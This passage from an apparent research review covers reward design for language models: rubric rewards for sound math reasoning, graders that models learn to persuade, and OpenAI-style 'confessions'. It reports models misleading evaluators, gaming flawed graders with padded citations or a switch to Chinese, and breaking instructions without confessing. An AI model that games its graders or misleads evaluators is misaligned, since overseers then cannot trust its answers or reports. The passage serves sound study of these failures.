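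They suspect that the model has often memorized the answer. When they made it give only a final answer, the correct one was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where its solutions had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% where they had other flaws. Recall can be a good enough basis for stating a stable fact, but a mathematical solution presents its derivation as the reason for the answer, so it is fair to fail a solution whose derivation doesn't support its answer.

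Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, using a reward that marked the whole solution out of 10. The baseline got 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the marks out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with points for things such as checking that a denominator isn't zero and linking each step to the next. It then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a small model trained to reproduce those scores supplied the rewards.

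Each trained model had up to 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was both correct and soundly argued. The rubric reward raised the share of problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6%. Counting only final answers, the share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so learning to justify its answers didn't make the model get fewer of them right. Few users would make 1,024 attempts, but the rubric-trained model was also ahead with fewer. Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and had more steps to get wrong.

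Gemini also judged whether the solutions were sound, so Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 solutions. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 that people considered unsound. But it rejected 93 of the 555 that people considered sound, or 17%, even though Mang and colleagues describe it as making very few false accusations. It rejected sound solutions from the two trained models at almost the same rate (17% and 16%), so its strictness doesn't explain the difference between them. The small model that supplied the rewards was less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

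The experiment is good evidence that rewarding sound reasoning can reduce unsupported answers without losing correct ones, but it isn't a clean test of the knowledge-based rule. The rubric score replaced the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer with partly sound working could also earn points, as it might under an excuse convention. A score out of 10 also gave the model more information than a pass or fail would, and the rubrics came from a much stronger model. A cleaner test would give credit only to solutions with both a correct final answer and a good rubric score.

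Mathematics also has almost no answers like B, because a valid derivation from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. A model can read a museum's website accurately and still give a false answer if the website is wrong.

### Graders that a model can persuade

When a grader judges how well supported an answer looks, a model can learn to make its answers look well supported. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides an early demonstration, in which training on an imperfect stand-in for human judgment taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correctness directly increased it, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, this reward gave the model no incentive to explain its correct answers convincingly, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

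Newer experiments use model graders or programs and keep a more reliable measure out of the training reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact program tracked the model's true score. After 150 steps of training against one flawed grader, the reported score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Another flawed grader measured only recall, or how much of the required material the model included. Training against it raised the model's citations from 6.1 to 7.4 per answer and its reported score to 0.974, while its true score fell to 0.692.

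The extra citations are close to what the scoring calculations predicted for excuses. But this experiment didn't involve excuses for errors, so it shows the tactic without measuring how much an excuse would encourage it.

A better grader can prevent much of this. In the same experiment, training against a language-model judge raised the true score to 0.865, almost the same as training against the exact program (0.871), and the model cited less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-4o-mini, the rewards rose sharply, but a reference panel of graders found much less improvement. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, it improved until the end. Even so, 15% to 21% of the new credit the stronger grader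 gave on medical questions was undeserved. That share didn't grow during training, which suggests that the model wasn't learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a similar difference when training Qwen3 8B to write code. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the reward came from running the code. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

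A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that graders with at least 92% accuracy improved a model, while those with at most 81% left it worse than before training. The grader in the 1,000-answer example was 81.5% accurate, and most of its mistakes were reasonable but false answers that it passed. Average accuracy is only a rough guide, because a model can exploit some mistakes and not others. Models can also adapt to a grader that is too strict. The review mentions some that switched to Chinese because a grader rejected answers in English.

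The review also covers an experiment that resembles training on shared errors, in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model was rewarded for mistakes it was already inclined to make, as it would be if a grader kept accepting B.

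### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a model to report when it has broken instructions, without giving it a reason to hide this. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't change the reward for the answer, so admitting that an answer is false doesn't excuse it.

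OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often it misbehaved and how often it confessed. For example, if it had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its breaches.

In another experiment, a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while the grader rated them more highly, as in the other experiments with weak graders. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they included nearly all the model's breaches. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier for a model than inventing one that will convince a grader. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof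 of concept that reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

Confessions might help graders identify the lucky guess in C. A model that guessed "16:00" could admit that it hadn't opened any page, so a grader without a log could distinguish its answer from the one in A. Confessions are less likely to reveal the error in B. Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake, and the model in B has no reason to think it made one. It could still report that it had read only the opening-hours page, which would help a grader decide whether the error was reasonable.

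### Comparing the two rules directly

None of these experiments directly compares a knowledge-based rule with an excuse convention. The closest comparison is a small test in *TruthRL*, in which Wei and colleagues tried several ways of adding a reward for good reasoning. In one version, a correct answer earned its point only if a model grader approved the reasoning, which resembles the knowledge-based rule. In another, approved reasoning added half a point to any answer, so a false answer with approved reasoning lost half a point instead of a whole one, as it would under a penalty excuse.

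The version resembling the knowledge-based rule produced 54.9% correct and 19.3% false answers, and the one resembling an excuse produced 55.2% and 19.1%. Training without any reasoning reward produced 56.6% and 19.4%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, two training runs with the same reward ended nearly 7 points apart.

The reasoning grader also saw the reference answer and was told to check whether the reasoning provided precise information for answering correctly. It would probably reject the reasoning in B, which leads to 18:00. Before training, it approved the reasoning behind only 12.1% of false answers. So the half-point probably went to few of the errors that an excuse convention is meant to cover.

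A proper comparison would train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward. If the penalty for a breach is 3 and an excuse reduces it to a fifth, the rewards could be as follows.

| Reward | True, good grounds | Reasonable false | Lucky true | Careless false | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-only | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Knowledge-based | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
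| Knowledge-based plus excuse | 1 | −0.6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Comparing the top two rows would show the effect of denying credit to lucky answers, and comparing the bottom two would show the effect of the excuse. The experimenters could write the web pages themselves, so they would know which answers were true and which the pages supported. Some pages would be out of date without any warning, and others would have a correction one click away. Outdated pages should be about as common as they are for real users.

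After training, the experimenters would test the models on new pages and count all five kinds of answer and how often each model checked a second page. With perfect grading, the excuse should mainly reduce checking. They could then repeat the training with a model grader that isn't told which pages are outdated. If the excuse trains the model to make its errors look reasonable, the grader would excuse a growing share of them, while the share that really were reasonable would grow more slowly or not at all.

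The experiment would have to be fairly large. If a model trained with one reward made careless errors on 12% of questions and a model trained with another made them on 10%, the experimenters would need nearly 4,000 test questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs for each reward, since chance differences between runs can be larger than 2 percentage points.
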